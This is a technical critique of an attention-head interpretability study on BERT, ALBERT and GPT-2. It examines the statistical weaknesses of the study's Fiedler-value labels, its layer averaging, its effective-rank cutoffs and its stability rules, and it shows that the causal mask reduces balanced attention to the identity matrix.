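Only the first row and the short window are mixing in the ordinary sense. None of the clustering heads groups tokens by what they have in common, except perhaps the sink head with the last 1% of its attention. These patterns are idealised, and real heads will rarely reach such extreme values. But sinks and local attention are among the most common attention patterns, so the claim that the labels relate to token clusters needs independent evidence.

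### Do low values go with token clusters?

*Part 1* offers one such check, the rank correlation across layers between the average Fiedler value and the number of token clusters. A correlation below −0.4 counts as a signal. The cluster counts come from HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups tokens in dense regions and leaves scattered ones unassigned.

The post reports a negative correlation for the bidirectional models and concludes from it that their attention and token geometry are two views of the same phenomenon. It gives no coefficients for BERT or ALBERT and no count of the model and prompt combinations that passed the −0.4 mark.

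With so few layers, a rank correlation below −0.4 can easily arise by chance. For 12 unrelated pairs of numbers, matching the 12 layers of BERT base, it happens about one time in ten. For 24 pairs, matching BERT large, it happens about one time in forty. These odds also assume that the layers are independent, but they aren't, because each layer only adds a correction to the vectors it receives. If neighbouring layers had a correlation of 0.8 in both series, a standard adjustment would reduce 24 layers to the equivalent of about five. The code also computes a p-value, but that calculation assumes independence too.

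Depth is a further problem, because any quantity that rises steadily through the layers has a rank correlation of −1 with any quantity that falls steadily, even if the two are unrelated. In BERT, the mix of heads changes with depth in ways that would move the average Fiedler value. Clark and colleagues found heads that attend to the previous or next token especially in the earlier layers, where they would lower the average. From the middle layers on, much of the attention goes to separators, which could raise the average.

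For ALBERT, the collapse of the tokens could produce the correlation by itself. The head labels leave out layers with an effective rank below 10, because once the tokens have merged, attention becomes nearly uniform and every Fiedler value approaches 1. The printed code for the correlation has no such filter. ALBERT base collapses after about 24 passes, so in a run of 48 passes about half of the layers would have high Fiedler values and few clusters. If the first half had lower values and more clusters, the expected rank correlation would be −0.75 even if the two measures were unrelated within each half.

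The follow-up post *transformers resist their own architecture* reports that in untrained ALBERT, the cluster count rises and then falls as the tokens collapse, which fits this concern. In the trained models, the count is consistently near 50. That must refer to the longer prompts, because 23 tokens can form at most 11 clusters of two or more. A rank correlation ignores the size of differences, so if the count stays close to 50, the result could depend on whether a layer has 49 clusters or 51.

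There is also little reason to expect the Fiedler value to follow the number of clusters. With k equal groups and a leakage of d, it is dk/(k − 1), so at a leakage of 20%, going from 40 groups to 60 lowers it only from 0.205 to 0.203. A strong correlation would have to come from changes in leakage, or from something else that varies with depth. The code already estimates the number of groups in the attention graph from its eigenvalues. It would make more sense to compare that estimate with the HDBSCAN count, since both count groups, although rings and other local patterns would distort the estimate.

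A better check would test whether the *same tokens* belong together in both cases. One could measure, separately for each head and layer, how much more tokens attend to members of their own HDBSCAN cluster than to tokens outside it that are equally far away in the prompt. Matching distances would keep a previous-token head from passing merely because neighbouring tokens often share a cluster.

Even a head that passed this test might not bring its tokens closer together. The Fiedler value measures how easily the balanced attention graph splits, but a head's effect on clustering also depends on its value matrix and on where the tokens started. For example, two heads with the same attention matrix get the same label, yet they can have opposite effects on a cluster if their value matrices have opposite signs. Conversely, the tokens in untrained ALBERT merge within about three layers, although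 *Part 1* labels all of that model's heads as mixing.

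## What is lost by averaging over layers

Each of these test patterns had a single Fiedler value, but a model produces one for every head at every layer. ALBERT base has 12 heads and normally makes 12 passes, which gives 144 values per prompt. *Part 1* reduces these to 12 labels by averaging each head's values over layers. The average hides how a head changes with depth, and in BERT and GPT-2 it probably combines values from unrelated heads. The layers included in the average also depend on the prompt, so a label can change for reasons unrelated to the head.

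### Different profiles with the same mean

Suppose one head has a Fiedler value of 0.05 at six of 12 layers and 0.95 at the other six, and another has a value of 0.50 at every layer. Both have a mean of 0.50, so both count as mixed heads. But the first nearly splits the prompt at six layers and mixes almost uniformly at the other six, while the second mixes to the same intermediate degree at every layer.

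*Part 1* describes mixed heads as having "variable behavior across layers" and the other two classes as consistent. The mean over layers doesn't support either description. If the values lie between 0 and 1 and their mean is F, their standard deviation can be anything from 0 to about √(F(1 − F)). That upper limit is 0.50 for a mean of 0.5 and 0.40 for a mean of 0.2, so a clustering head can vary almost as much as a mixed one. The table shows how widely individual layers can vary under a given label.

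| Values at 12 layers | Mean | Label | Layers that fit the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| six at 0.05, six at 0.95 | 0.500 | mixed | 0 |
| twelve at 0.50 | 0.500 | mixed | 12 |
| seven at 0, five at 0.71 | 0.296 | clustering | 7 |
| one at 0, eleven at 0.32 | 0.293 | clustering | 1 |
| one at 1, eleven at 0.68 | 0.707 | mixing | 1 |

Averaging also discards the order of the values. The clustering theory predicts low values first and high ones once the tokens have merged, but a head with the same values in reverse order would have the same mean. In a passage marked as provisional, *Part 1* says that heads in ALBERT base change their behaviour over successive passes. If so, a single label per head leaves out that change.

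Even a head with the same low value at every layer may group tokens differently from one layer to the next. Suppose that, on the earlier prompt "red blue seven nine", a head splits attention evenly within the pairs red–blue and seven–nine at one layer, then within red–seven and blue–nine at the next. Both layers have a Fiedler value of 0, so the mean is 0. But if each layer simply replaced every token's vector with its attention average, each token would hold a quarter of every original vector after two layers, the same result as one layer of uniform attention. A head with a mean of 0 can therefore mix the prompt completely if its groups change between layers.

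### Heads that share only a number

ALBERT applies the same block at every layer, so a head's average over layers at least describes a single head. In BERT and GPT-2, head 3 of layer 2 and head 3 of layer 9 have separate weights and share only an index, so averaging them combines two unrelated heads.

Head numbers are arbitrary, because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads and the order of addition does not matter. If we swap the query, key and value matrices of heads 3 and 7 in any layer, along with the matching parts of the matrix that combines the heads, the model still computes the same function.

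A small example shows what this does to the labels. Consider a model with two layers and two heads per layer:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Layer 1** | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Layer 2** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Mean** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Label** | mixed | mixed |

Now swap the numbers of the two heads in layer 2:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Layer 1** | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Layer 2** | 0.1 | 0.9 |
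| **Mean** | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Label** | clustering | mixing |

The model and its output on every prompt are the same, but both labels have changed. A label that depends on an arbitrary numbering can't be a property of the model or of a head's weights.

Averaging unrelated heads also pushes the labels towards "mixed". Suppose that each of the 144 heads in BERT base has a value of either 0.05 or 0.95, with equal probability and independently of the others, so that none is mixed. The average over layers for a given head number still falls between 0.3 and 0.7 about 85% of the time, so most of the labels would be "mixed". With the 24 layers of BERT large, the figure rises to about 98%.

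Averaging can also hide changes between prompts. If one of these heads switched from 0.05 to 0.95 on a new prompt, the 12-layer average would move by only 0.075, which is usually too little to change the label.

It is unclear whether the study averages BERT and GPT-2 this way. *Part 1* says it averages each head's value over every active layer, and it makes no exception for models with separate weights. The code stores each layer's values as a list ordered by head number, so such an average would be natural to compute. But the printed excerpts omit the lines that compute the average, so confirming this would require the full repository. On the most literal reading, BERT base gets 12 labels for its 144 heads, one for each head number.

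The rank correlation between Fiedler values and cluster counts doesn't have this problem, because its average over all heads *within* a layer doesn't depend on how the heads are numbered.

### What convergence does to every head

Suppose all n tokens have merged into the same vector x, as they nearly do in ALBERT base far beyond its normal depth. Every comparison in the attention formula then equals ⟨Qx, Kx⟩. Position can't separate the tokens either, because these models add positional information to the vectors at the input, and merged vectors no longer differ in it. In a bidirectional model, every attention weight is therefore 1/n whatever Q and K are, and every head has a Fiedler value of 1 (or n/(n − 1) if the code ignores self-attention).

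The tokens don't have to merge completely. Call β⟨Qxᵢ, Kxⱼ⟩ the score of token j for token i, and suppose that the scores in each row differ by at most δ. Sinkhorn normalisation only multiplies whole rows and columns by constants, which leaves PᵢⱼPₖₗ/(PᵢₗPₖⱼ) as it was in the original matrix A. From the scores, this ratio is at least exp(−2δ), so

PᵢⱼPₖₗ ≥ exp(−2δ) PᵢₗPₖⱼ

Adding this up over all k and l gives nPᵢⱼ ≥ exp(−2δ), since the rows and columns of P each sum to 1. Every link therefore has at least exp(−2δ) times its weight under uniform attention. With self-attention included, it follows that

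λ₂ ≥ exp(−2δ)

For δ = 0.17, the right-hand side is 0.71. So if, in every row, the most attended token gets at most about 1.19 times as much attention as the least attended one, the head is a mixing head at that layer.

These saturated values would distort any average over the whole run, so a head's label would depend on how long the author chose to run the model. Suppose a head in ALBERT base has a value of 0.2 for the first 24 passes and a value of 1 after that, because the tokens have merged. Its mean is 0.20 over 12 or 24 passes, which makes it a clustering head, but 0.47 over 36 passes and 0.60 over 48, which makes it mixed.

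### Effective rank and the cut at 10

*Part 1* therefore includes only its active layers, which it selects by effective rank. This measure, which the post takes from Roy and Vetterli (2007), estimates how many directions the token vectors occupy. The code puts the n vectors of a layer into a matrix with one row per token and computes its singular values σ₁, σ₂, and so on, each of which measures how much the vectors extend along one direction. It divides each singular value by their sum and takes the exponential of the entropy:

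pₖ = σₖ / Σⱼ σⱼ

effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ)

The effective rank is 1 when all tokens lie along one direction, since only σ₁ is then positive, and 50 when they extend equally along 50 directions. It changes smoothly between these cases, so it requires no cutoff for ignoring small singular values.

A layer counts as active if its effective rank is at least 10, a threshold fixed in the code. According to the post, saturation begins well before full collapse, but there is no plot of Fiedler values against effective rank, which would show where it begins.

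However, tokens can have a low effective rank without having merged into a single cluster. Nine tight clusters of equal size, at right angles to each other, have an effective rank of 9. If heads attend within those clusters, their Fiedler values are close to 0. The two separate pairs from the metastable phase of the theory have an effective rank of 2 and almost no attention between them at β = 9. For another of its measures, *Part 1* keeps layers down to rank 2 because two separate clusters are still meaningful structure. The cutoff at 10 may therefore exclude the layers with the clearest clustering from the head labels.

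The cut affects the models very differently. On long prompts, ALBERT xlarge stays above about 55, so all of its layers count. ALBERT base falls to about 1.4 on the Wikipedia passage when it runs past its normal depth. Untrained ALBERT base falls to between 1.1 and 1.6 almost immediately, so only the first few layers can determine its labels. Comparisons between trained and untrained ALBERT may therefore compare an average over a dozen or more layers with an average over two or three. This probably doesn't change the untrained model's label, since the post describes its attention as nearly uniform from the start.

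The code also keeps the token vectors at their original lengths, so one very long vector can lower the effective rank even if the other tokens remain spread out. This should matter more for GPT-2 than for BERT and ALBERT, which normalise their vectors at the end of each layer.

### Different layers on different prompts

The number of singular values can't exceed the number of tokens, so neither can the effective rank. To count as active, a layer needs more than 40% of the highest possible rank for the prompt of about 23 tokens, but little more than 2% for the Wikipedia passage of about 450 tokens.

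A simple case shows how much this matters. Let all token vectors have length 1 and every pair have the same inner product c. The largest singular value is then √(1 + (n − 1)c), and the other n − 1 are √(1 − c). The effective rank works out as follows:

| Inner product c of every pair | 23 tokens | 450 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 410 |
| 0.9 | 12.7 | 306 |
| 0.95 | 9.7 | 250 |
| 0.999 | 2.2 | 23 |
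| 0.9999 | 1.4 | 4.6 |

At an inner product of 0.95, the layer is left out of the average for the short prompt but included for the long one, even though the tokens are equally close together on both. On the long prompt, the layer would be left out only once the inner product reached about 0.9997. Real tokens are not equally far apart, but the same tendency will affect them, because a long prompt has many more small singular values that together raise the entropy.

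The cut can therefore also fail in the opposite way, by keeping layers where attention is already saturated. If Q and K are identity matrices and β = 1, inner products of at least 0.95 mean that the scores in a row differ by at most 0.05. By the bound above, every Fiedler value is then at least 0.90. On a prompt of 450 tokens, such a layer could have an effective rank of 250 and would easily pass the test. In a real model, attention need not be saturated at this point, because trained Q and K matrices may magnify small differences between tokens. Effective rank is thus only an indirect way to detect saturation.

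Part of the problem comes from using unsquared singular values in the formula. Squaring them would give an effective rank at c = 0.95 of 1.4 for 23 tokens and 1.7 for 450. An earlier draft of the post's explanation used the squared form, and *Part 1* notes that the two forms differ and that its results use the unsquared one. The squared form would need a new cutoff, since 10 would be far too strict.

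Averaging over different layers on different prompts can make a constant head look variable. Suppose a head has the same 12 Fiedler values on every prompt, rising in equal steps from 0.10 at the first layer to 0.98 at the last. If all 12 layers are active, its mean is 0.54 and it is a mixed head. If only the first five are active on the short prompt, its mean there is 0.26 and it is a clustering head. *Part 1* would call this head content-driven, although its values don't depend on the content.

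It is also unclear how a head is classified if no layer reaches a rank of 10, which is most likely on the short prompt. The printed rule assigns "mixing" if the mean is below neither of the two cutoffs. The code does most of its arithmetic in NumPy, a Python library in which the mean of an empty list is "not a number", and this value does not count as below either cutoff. Unless the code handles this case separately, it would label a head with no data as mixing.

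### Alternatives to the mean

According to the printed code, the study already stores a Fiedler value for every head at every layer, so better summaries would not require running the models again.

For BERT and GPT-2, the obvious change is to label every head in every layer separately, which is how other work usually treats heads. For example, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces* (2026) identifies head 7 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small as a hub in its graph of relationships between heads. Averaging that head with the eleven heads numbered 7 in the other layers would make such a finding impossible. With separate labels, each head would also keep its label if the heads were renumbered.

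The drawback of labeling each layer's heads separately is that each label rests on a single attention matrix per prompt, and single values cross the cutoffs more easily than averages. Suppose a head's value varies around 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.1, independently from prompt to prompt. It stays above 0.3 on all eight natural prompts only about 5% of the time. An average of 12 such values, if they also vary independently across layers, stays above 0.3 on all eight about 71% of the time. Separate labels would make fewer heads look stable, and some of the changes would be noise near a cutoff. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so quite a few would also look stable or variable by chance.

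For ALBERT, where a head is the same head at every pass, the full depth profile is more informative. Plotting a head's Fiedler value against the number of passes, with a curve for each prompt, would show the spread and order of the values and make a sudden rise to 1 as the tokens merge easy to see. Someone would still have to decide how different two curves must be before the head counts as variable. The same plot would make no sense for BERT, where a head number refers to a different head in each layer. A grid of layers and heads works better there, as long as readers don't look for patterns down the columns. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* offers this kind of detail for another quantity, through a dashboard that lets readers explore models by layer and head.

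Reporting the share of layers in which a head falls into each class keeps some of the variation that an average hides. The head that alternates between 0.05 and 0.95 would be 50% clustering and 50% mixing, while the constant head would be 100% mixed. These percentages fit in a table with one row per head, but they hide the order of the layers and exaggerate small differences near a cutoff. For example, a head at 0.29 in every layer is 100% clustering, and one at 0.31 is 100% mixed. For BERT, one could instead report the share of *heads* in each class at every layer, which doesn't depend on how the heads are numbered. That would show how routing changes with depth, but not whether any particular head keeps its role.

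None of these summaries settles which layers to include, so they should all use the same layers on every prompt. One option is to keep only layers that are active on all prompts. The 23-token prompt would then largely determine the selection, and in untrained ALBERT there might be no layers left. Leaving out that prompt would help, but it is the only short text in the study. Another option is to shorten all prompts to the same length, but matching 23 tokens would discard most of the longer texts. The author's code can already cut the Wikipedia passage to lengths such as 64 and 128 tokens, so it could at least be used to measure how many layers drop out as a prompt gets shorter.

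For ALBERT base, the 12 passes of its normal depth are a natural fixed set. The share of token pairs with an inner product above 0.9 is still near 0 at that point, so saturation from merged tokens should be rare. This set would leave out the extra passes added to watch the tokens merge, but those passes run the model past the depth used in training, so they are a poor basis for deciding what role its heads learned.

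## Testing whether a label holds across prompts

*Part 1* calls a head stable, and attributes its role to the weights, only if its label is the same on every prompt. If even one label differs, it calls the head variable and its role content-driven. This rule applies to a single trained model run on different texts. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) examines a different kind of stability, which is whether two teams that train the same architecture on the same data end up with the same heads.

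### Results for ALBERT and BERT

For the trained bidirectional models, *Part 1* reports content-driven labels in BERT and learned clustering heads in ALBERT, without giving counts. The code produces a consistency table with a verdict for every head in every model, but the post doesn't include it. Readers would need output from the public repository or a new run of the code to see how many of ALBERT's heads are clustering heads, how many of BERT's heads change their label, and which prompts cause the changes.

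The verdicts on ALBERT and BERT also rest on different comparisons. ALBERT's clustering heads count as learned because untrained ALBERT has only mixing heads. This compares trained weights with untrained ones, so it doesn't show that any clustering head keeps its label on all eight texts. The verdict on BERT does concern changes between prompts, but a provisional version of the text only describes variable heads in BERT as "expected", and the revised version presents them as a result without adding figures.

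The follow-up post, *transformers resist their own architecture*, plots Fiedler values for ALBERT at each depth. The trained model's values stay well below those of its random twin and rise only when the model runs past its training depth. The plotted values are averages over all heads, so they would not show an individual head changing its label from prompt to prompt.

The same post warns that raw Fiedler values are not comparable across architectures. This is a problem for the contrast between BERT and ALBERT, because the stability rule applies the same two cuts to both. If BERT's values were near a cut and ALBERT's were far from both, more heads would be labelled variable in BERT even if the values in both models changed by the same amount across prompts.

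The BERT result is also harder to interpret if each label averages unrelated heads from 12 layers. Many such labels can change only if the averages lie close to a cutoff or many heads shift together. A difference in prompt length alone could cause a shared shift.

### Small changes near a cut

Suppose one head's values range from 0.28 to 0.32 on the eight prompts, and another's range from 0.35 to 0.65. The first head counts as variable because it crosses the cut at 0.3. The second counts as a stable mixed head, although its range is more than seven times as wide. With two equal groups of tokens, the first head sends between 14% and 16% of its attention to the other group, and the second sends between 17.5% and 32.5%. Under the rule, the first head's role would be considered content-driven even though its behavior is nearly constant, while the second head's role would be attributed to the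 weights.

Whether a head keeps its label across prompts depends heavily on how far its average is from the nearest cut. If a head's values are normally distributed across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.05, a head with an average of 0.50 almost always gets the same label on eight prompts. A head averaging 0.35 does so 25% of the time, and one averaging 0.32 only 3% of the time.

A head centred exactly on a cut is equally likely to fall on either side. Its chance of getting the same label on eight independent prompts is

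2 × (1/2)⁸ = 1/128

or 0.8%. This holds whether its values vary by 0.2 or by 0.002.

### All-or-nothing agreement

Another drawback of requiring every label to match is that the result depends on the number of prompts. If a head gets its usual label with probability q on each prompt, independently, all P labels match with probability q^P (ignoring the tiny chance that it gets the same unusual label every time).

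| Chance of the usual label on one prompt | Passes 8 prompts | Passes 20 prompts | Passes 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 17% | 1% | below 0.01% |
| 0.90 | 43% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 36% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 82% | 61% |

If all 12 heads in ALBERT base had a q of 0.95, we would expect about eight stable heads and four variable ones on the study's prompts, and the difference between the two groups would be due to chance. Adding prompts would only turn more of the stable heads into variable ones, whereas more data normally makes an estimate more precise.

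Passing eight prompts is also weak evidence that a role doesn't depend on the input. A head with a q of 0.69 passes about 5% of the time, so by the usual 95% standard, eight matching labels can't rule out that the head changes its label on up to 31% of similar texts. Fifty matching labels would lower that limit to about 6%.

Reporting the share of prompts on which a head gets its most common label would be more informative. A head with the same label on 57 of 60 prompts has a share of 95%, with a 95% interval of about 86% to 98% if the prompts are independent. Testing more prompts would narrow the interval instead of making the head more likely to be labelled "variable". The share still depends on the cuts, so it can't replace an analysis of the Fiedler values.

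### Length and content

If a head changes its label only on the 23-token prompt, the cause could be the prompt's length, the abrupt change of subject between its two sentences, or the layers that drop out of the average.

As the ten-token window showed, length alone can change a local head's label. This can happen even if the shortest prompt is left out. If the tokens are arranged in a ring, a head that attends evenly to the 75 tokens on each side has a Fiedler value of 0.36 at 306 tokens, the length of the academic text, and 0.14 at 512 tokens, the length of the *Iliad* excerpt. It would be labeled mixed on the academic text and clustering on the *Iliad* excerpt.

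### Splitting the values into parts

A better test works with the Fiedler values and asks where their variation comes from. Call Fₕₚ the layer-averaged value of head h on prompt p, and write it as

Fₕₚ = μ + aₕ + bₚ + gₕₚ

Here μ is the overall average, and aₕ is how far head h lies above or below it. The prompt effect bₚ is how much prompt p shifts the average head. The remainder gₕₚ is the head-by-prompt interaction, the part of head h's response to prompt p that the other terms don't predict. If a short prompt raises every head by 0.15, that shift belongs to bₚ. If code raises one head and lowers the others, the difference appears in gₕₚ.

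The next table applies this to four invented heads. The first prompt is short and the other three have equal lengths.

| | Two sentences | Prose | Code | French | Mean | Verdict of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Head A** | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.20 | variable |
| **Head B** | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.42 | stable |
| **Head C** | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.64 | variable |
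| **Head D** | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.50 | stable |
| **Mean** | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 | |

Heads A, B and C move in parallel, always 0.22 apart. A and C are classed as variable only because the short prompt raises their values past a cutoff, while the same rise leaves B in the mixed range. Head D rises from 0.33 on prose to 0.57 on code, where the other three fall by 0.08. It is the only head that responds to the text differently from the others, yet it counts as stable under the rule because all four of its values lie between 0.3 and 0.7.

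The overall average is 0.44. Head D's average is 0.06 above it, and the code prompt's is 0.05 below it, so the model without interaction predicts 0.44 + 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.45 for head D on code. The actual value is 0.57, which leaves an interaction of 0.12. On prose, the same calculation gives −0.12. The interactions for A, B and C are 0.04 on prose and −0.04 on code, and they arise only because head D shifts the column averages.

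To compare the three sources of variation, let H be the number of heads and P the number of prompts, both 4 here. The standard method computes three mean squares:

M(head) = P Σₕ aₕ² / (H − 1) = 0.1355

M(prompt) = H Σₚ bₚ² / (P − 1) = 0.0400

M(interaction) = Σₕₚ gₕₚ² / ((H − 1)(P − 1)) = 0.0043

Interaction alone would make the row and column averages differ a little, so the method subtracts its mean square from the other two:

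σ²(head) = (0.1355 − 0.0043) / 4 = 0.0328

σ²(prompt) = (0.0400 − 0.0043) / 4 = 0.0089

σ²(interaction) = 0.0043

The intraclass correlation is the head's share of the total variance:

ICC = σ²(head) / (σ²(head) + σ²(prompt) + σ²(interaction)) = 0.71

The value 0.71 is the expected correlation between the heads' values on one randomly chosen prompt and their values on another, counting shifts that affect all heads as disagreement. Leaving the prompt variance out of the denominator gives 0.88, which measures how consistent the differences between heads are across prompts. The gap between 0.71 and 0.88 comes from the short prompt, which raises the values of all four heads by a similar amount. A study should report both figures, since a role can depend on the prompt through shifts shared by all heads or through changes in the differences between them.

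The ICC is a single number for the whole set of heads, so it can't show which heads respond to content. To find them, one can compute the root mean square of each head's interactions. In the example, this is 0.085 for head D, which the rule missed, and 0.028 for each of the others.

The ICC can be low even when heads barely change, if their averages are also close together. When the head averages and the interaction both have a standard deviation of only 0.01, the ICC can't exceed 0.5. The standard deviations should therefore be reported with the ICC. In the example, they are 0.18 for heads, 0.09 for prompts and 0.07 for the interaction.

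On the real data, the method would use the same layers for every prompt, with 144 rows for BERT base (one for each head in each layer) and 12 for ALBERT base. Values near 0 or 1 have little room to vary, so heads with those values will look steadier than heads in the middle. The analysis would be worth repeating on a scale that spreads out values near 0 and 1.

### More passages of each kind

The decomposition still can't show whether head D responds to code in general or only to this piece of code. Testing that requires other passages of code. *Part 1* reports that the same model and prompt yield the same plateaus across runs, but a trained model without random elements always gives the same output for the same input, so rerunning this passage would add no evidence.

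Suppose head D has values of 0.57, 0.55 and 0.59 on three pieces of code, and 0.33, 0.35 and 0.31 on three pieces of prose. The head then clearly distinguishes code from prose. If the values were instead 0.57, 0.36 and 0.42 on code and 0.33, 0.52 and 0.45 on prose, the averages would be 0.45 and 0.43, and the head would be responding to individual passages. The study has only one passage of each kind, so it would give only the first value in each list, which is the same in both cases. With several passages per kind, the interaction gₕₚ splits into a part for the kind of text and a part for the passage.

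A provisional version of the post includes the question of whether any class of prompt behaves differently, and answering it requires this replication. The existing prompt set is also a little less varied than the post suggests. The conclusion of *Part 1* lists Greek among the languages covered, but *transformers resist their own architecture* describes the *Iliad* excerpt as English.

A workable set might contain six kinds of text with ten passages each, all 256 tokens long. The attention graph has one node per token, so matching the passages in tokens keeps the graph the same size. The passages will unavoidably differ in word count, because a vocabulary built for English tends to break French words and LaTeX commands into more tokens.

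One could then cut the same 60 passages to 128 and 64 tokens, as the study's code can already do for the Wikipedia passage, to see whether length affects prose and code equally. This would add little work, since 60 passages at three lengths would produce 25,920 attention matrices for BERT base, none larger than 256 by 256.

### Chance agreement and resampling

A high share of stable heads may mean only that one label is very common, so a study that still reports labels should compare their agreement with the agreement expected by chance. Suppose that 98% of heads are clustering heads on every prompt, and that the other 2% are picked at random each time. A head then gets the same label on eight prompts with probability 0.98⁸, or 85%, even though the labels contain no information about individual heads. With three equally common labels assigned at random, the probability would be 0.05%.

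A suitable baseline is to shuffle the labels among the heads, separately for each prompt. This preserves how common each label is on each prompt but removes any link between a head's labels on different prompts. In the worked example, three of the four heads are mixed on every prompt, and no other label occurs on all four prompts. After shuffling, a head can therefore be stable only if it is mixed on every prompt, which has probability (3/4)⁴ = 0.32. The example has two stable heads, hardly more than the 1.3 that shuffling would produce on average.

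A related measure, Fleiss's kappa, uses pairs of prompts instead of requiring all of them to agree. It compares the observed agreement p₀ with the agreement pₑ expected from the overall frequency of the labels:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The labels for heads B and D match on all six pairs of prompts, and those for A and C match on three, so p₀ is 0.75. Of the 16 labels, 12 are mixed, 3 clustering and 1 mixing, so pₑ = (12² + 3² + 1²)/16² = 0.60. This gives a kappa of 0.37, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When every head has the same label on every prompt, as in untrained ALBERT, pₑ is 1, kappa is undefined, and the agreement can't show that individual heads have distinct roles.

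Resampling prompts gives an interval for each of these figures. One draws P prompts at random from the original P, allowing repeats, and recomputes the figure. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw must include a prompt's values for all heads, since they share its prompt effect. The heads should stay fixed, because a study of ALBERT base includes every head in the model. With several passages per kind of text, one would resample passages within each kind.

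In the worked example, all four heads are stable in the 32% of such draws that leave out the short prompt, and only two are stable in nearly all the others. The interval for the share of stable heads runs from 50% to 100%, so we learn very little about that share from the data. The ICC is less sensitive to the short prompt, rising from 0.71 to 0.83 if we drop it.

Resampling also suits the ICC better than the share of stable heads. Some prompts are drawn more than once, so a draw of eight contains only about five different prompts on average. A head's labels are then more likely to all agree, which inflates the share. With only eight prompts, even an interval for the ICC would be rough. About a third of the draws would leave out the study's only short prompt.

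### The parallel rule for when clusters settle

*Part 1* applies a similar rule to the depth at which token clusters settle. For each prompt, the code computes the share of token pairs at each layer with an inner product above 0.9. It then finds the layer where the first plateau begins. A plateau is a run of at least three layers over which the highest and lowest shares differ by less than 10% of their mean. If the standard deviation of these onsets across prompts is below 2 layers, *Part 1* calls the onset weight-level. Otherwise, it calls the onset content-driven.

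This cutoff has the same weakness as those for the heads. If the first plateau begins at layer 3 on seven prompts and at layer 9 on the eighth, the standard deviation is 1.98 and the onset counts as weight-level. If the plateau on the eighth prompt began at layer 10 instead, the standard deviation would be 2.32 and the onset would count as content-driven. Now suppose there are four prompts of English prose, where the onset is always layer 3, and four of other text, where it is always layer 6. The onset then depends entirely on the kind of text, but it still counts as weight-level because the standard deviation is 1.5.

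Even the formula for the standard deviation can change the test's result. The printed code calls NumPy's `std` function with its default setting, which divides by the number of prompts. Dividing by one less than that number, as is usual for a sample, would change 1.90 to 2.03.

The rule also doesn't adjust for a model's depth. Two layers are a sixth of BERT base but a twenty-fourth of GPT-2 XL. If the standard deviation of onset were 10% of the depth in both models, it would be 1.2 layers in BERT base and 4.8 in GPT-2 XL, and the rule would label BERT base weight-level and GPT-2 XL content-driven. The provisional version of the post described onset as weight-level in the GPT-2 family and content-driven in BERT. The revised version reports that onset moves with the prompt in the larger GPT-2 models and is essentially fixed in ALBERT.

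ALBERT's fixed onset may be an artifact of how the code counts plateaus. If no token pair has an inner product above 0.9 at three successive layers, the share of such pairs is exactly 0 at each of them, and the printed code counts this as a plateau. The first "plateau" could then begin at the first layer, before any clusters have formed. In ALBERT base, the share is still near 0 after the normal 12 passes, so this could happen on many prompts and make the onset look constant. A share of exactly 0 is much more likely on short prompts, since a prompt of 23 tokens has only 253 pairs and one of 512 has 130,816. The function that selects the first plateau may exclude such cases, but the post doesn't print it. The author acknowledges the opposite problem, that a fully collapsed run also counts as a long plateau.

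Expressing onsets as a fraction of the model's depth would make models easier to compare, and a confidence interval for the standard deviation would show how imprecise an estimate from eight prompts is. If the onsets are roughly normally distributed, a sample standard deviation of 2 layers is compatible with a true value from 1.3 to 4.1 layers.

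## How the causal mask produces a false stable role

*Part 1* reports that every head in trained GPT-2 gets the clustering label on every prompt. All the heads therefore pass the stability rule, which would make clustering a property of GPT-2's weights. But untrained GPT-2 Large gets the same result, with 100% stable clustering heads and a Fiedler value of about 0.000. Random weights contain no learned routing, so the author attributes the labels to the causal mask and suspends the claim about GPT-2.

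In untrained ALBERT, which has no mask, all heads are instead stable mixing heads, with a Fiedler value of about 0.97. The two controls also differ in depth, width and whether layers share weights, although *Part 1* treats the mask as the only difference, so the comparison alone would be fairly weak evidence. A short proof makes the case much stronger by showing that balancing a causal attention matrix removes everything specific to the head.

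The stability rule doesn't cover a role produced by the causal mask, because the mask is a fixed part of the architecture, not of the weights or the content.

### Why balancing erases a causal head

A causal attention matrix has only zeros above its main diagonal, and they stay zero under Sinkhorn normalisation because it multiplies rows and columns by positive numbers. Sinkhorn and Knopp (1967) proved in *Concerning nonnegative matrices and doubly stochastic matrices* that this process converges to a doubly stochastic matrix exactly when the original matrix has a positive diagonal, meaning a set of positive entries with exactly one in each row and column. Every token in a causal head gives some attention to itself, so the main diagonal meets this condition and the process converges to a limit P.

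This limit has zeros above the diagonal, and its rows and columns all sum to 1. Only one matrix fits that description:

1. The first row can have only one non-zero entry, P₁₁, so P₁₁ = 1.
2. The first column also sums to 1, so all its other entries are 0.
3. The second row now has only P₂₂ left, so P₂₂ = 1, and the rest of the second column is 0.
4. The same argument applies to each later row in turn.

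P is therefore the identity matrix, in which each token attends only to itself. The Laplacian I − P is then zero, and so is its Fiedler value. The limit is the same for any prompt and any Q and K, whether the head attends uniformly to all earlier tokens or keeps two groups apart.

Two tokens are enough to see how this happens. The first token must give all its attention to itself. If the second gives a share x to the first, the matrix is

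A = [1, 0; x, 1 − x]

with a semicolon between the rows. Its columns sum to 1 + x and 1 − x. Dividing by these sums and then rescaling the second row changes x to

x / (1 + 2x)

so each round adds 2 to 1/x. The starting value soon stops mattering:

| Rounds | x starts at 0.5 | x starts at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 0.00495 | 0.00497 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

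Before balancing, the two heads have textbook Fiedler values of 0.53 and 1.13, counting self-attention. After 100 rounds of balancing, both values are about 0.005.

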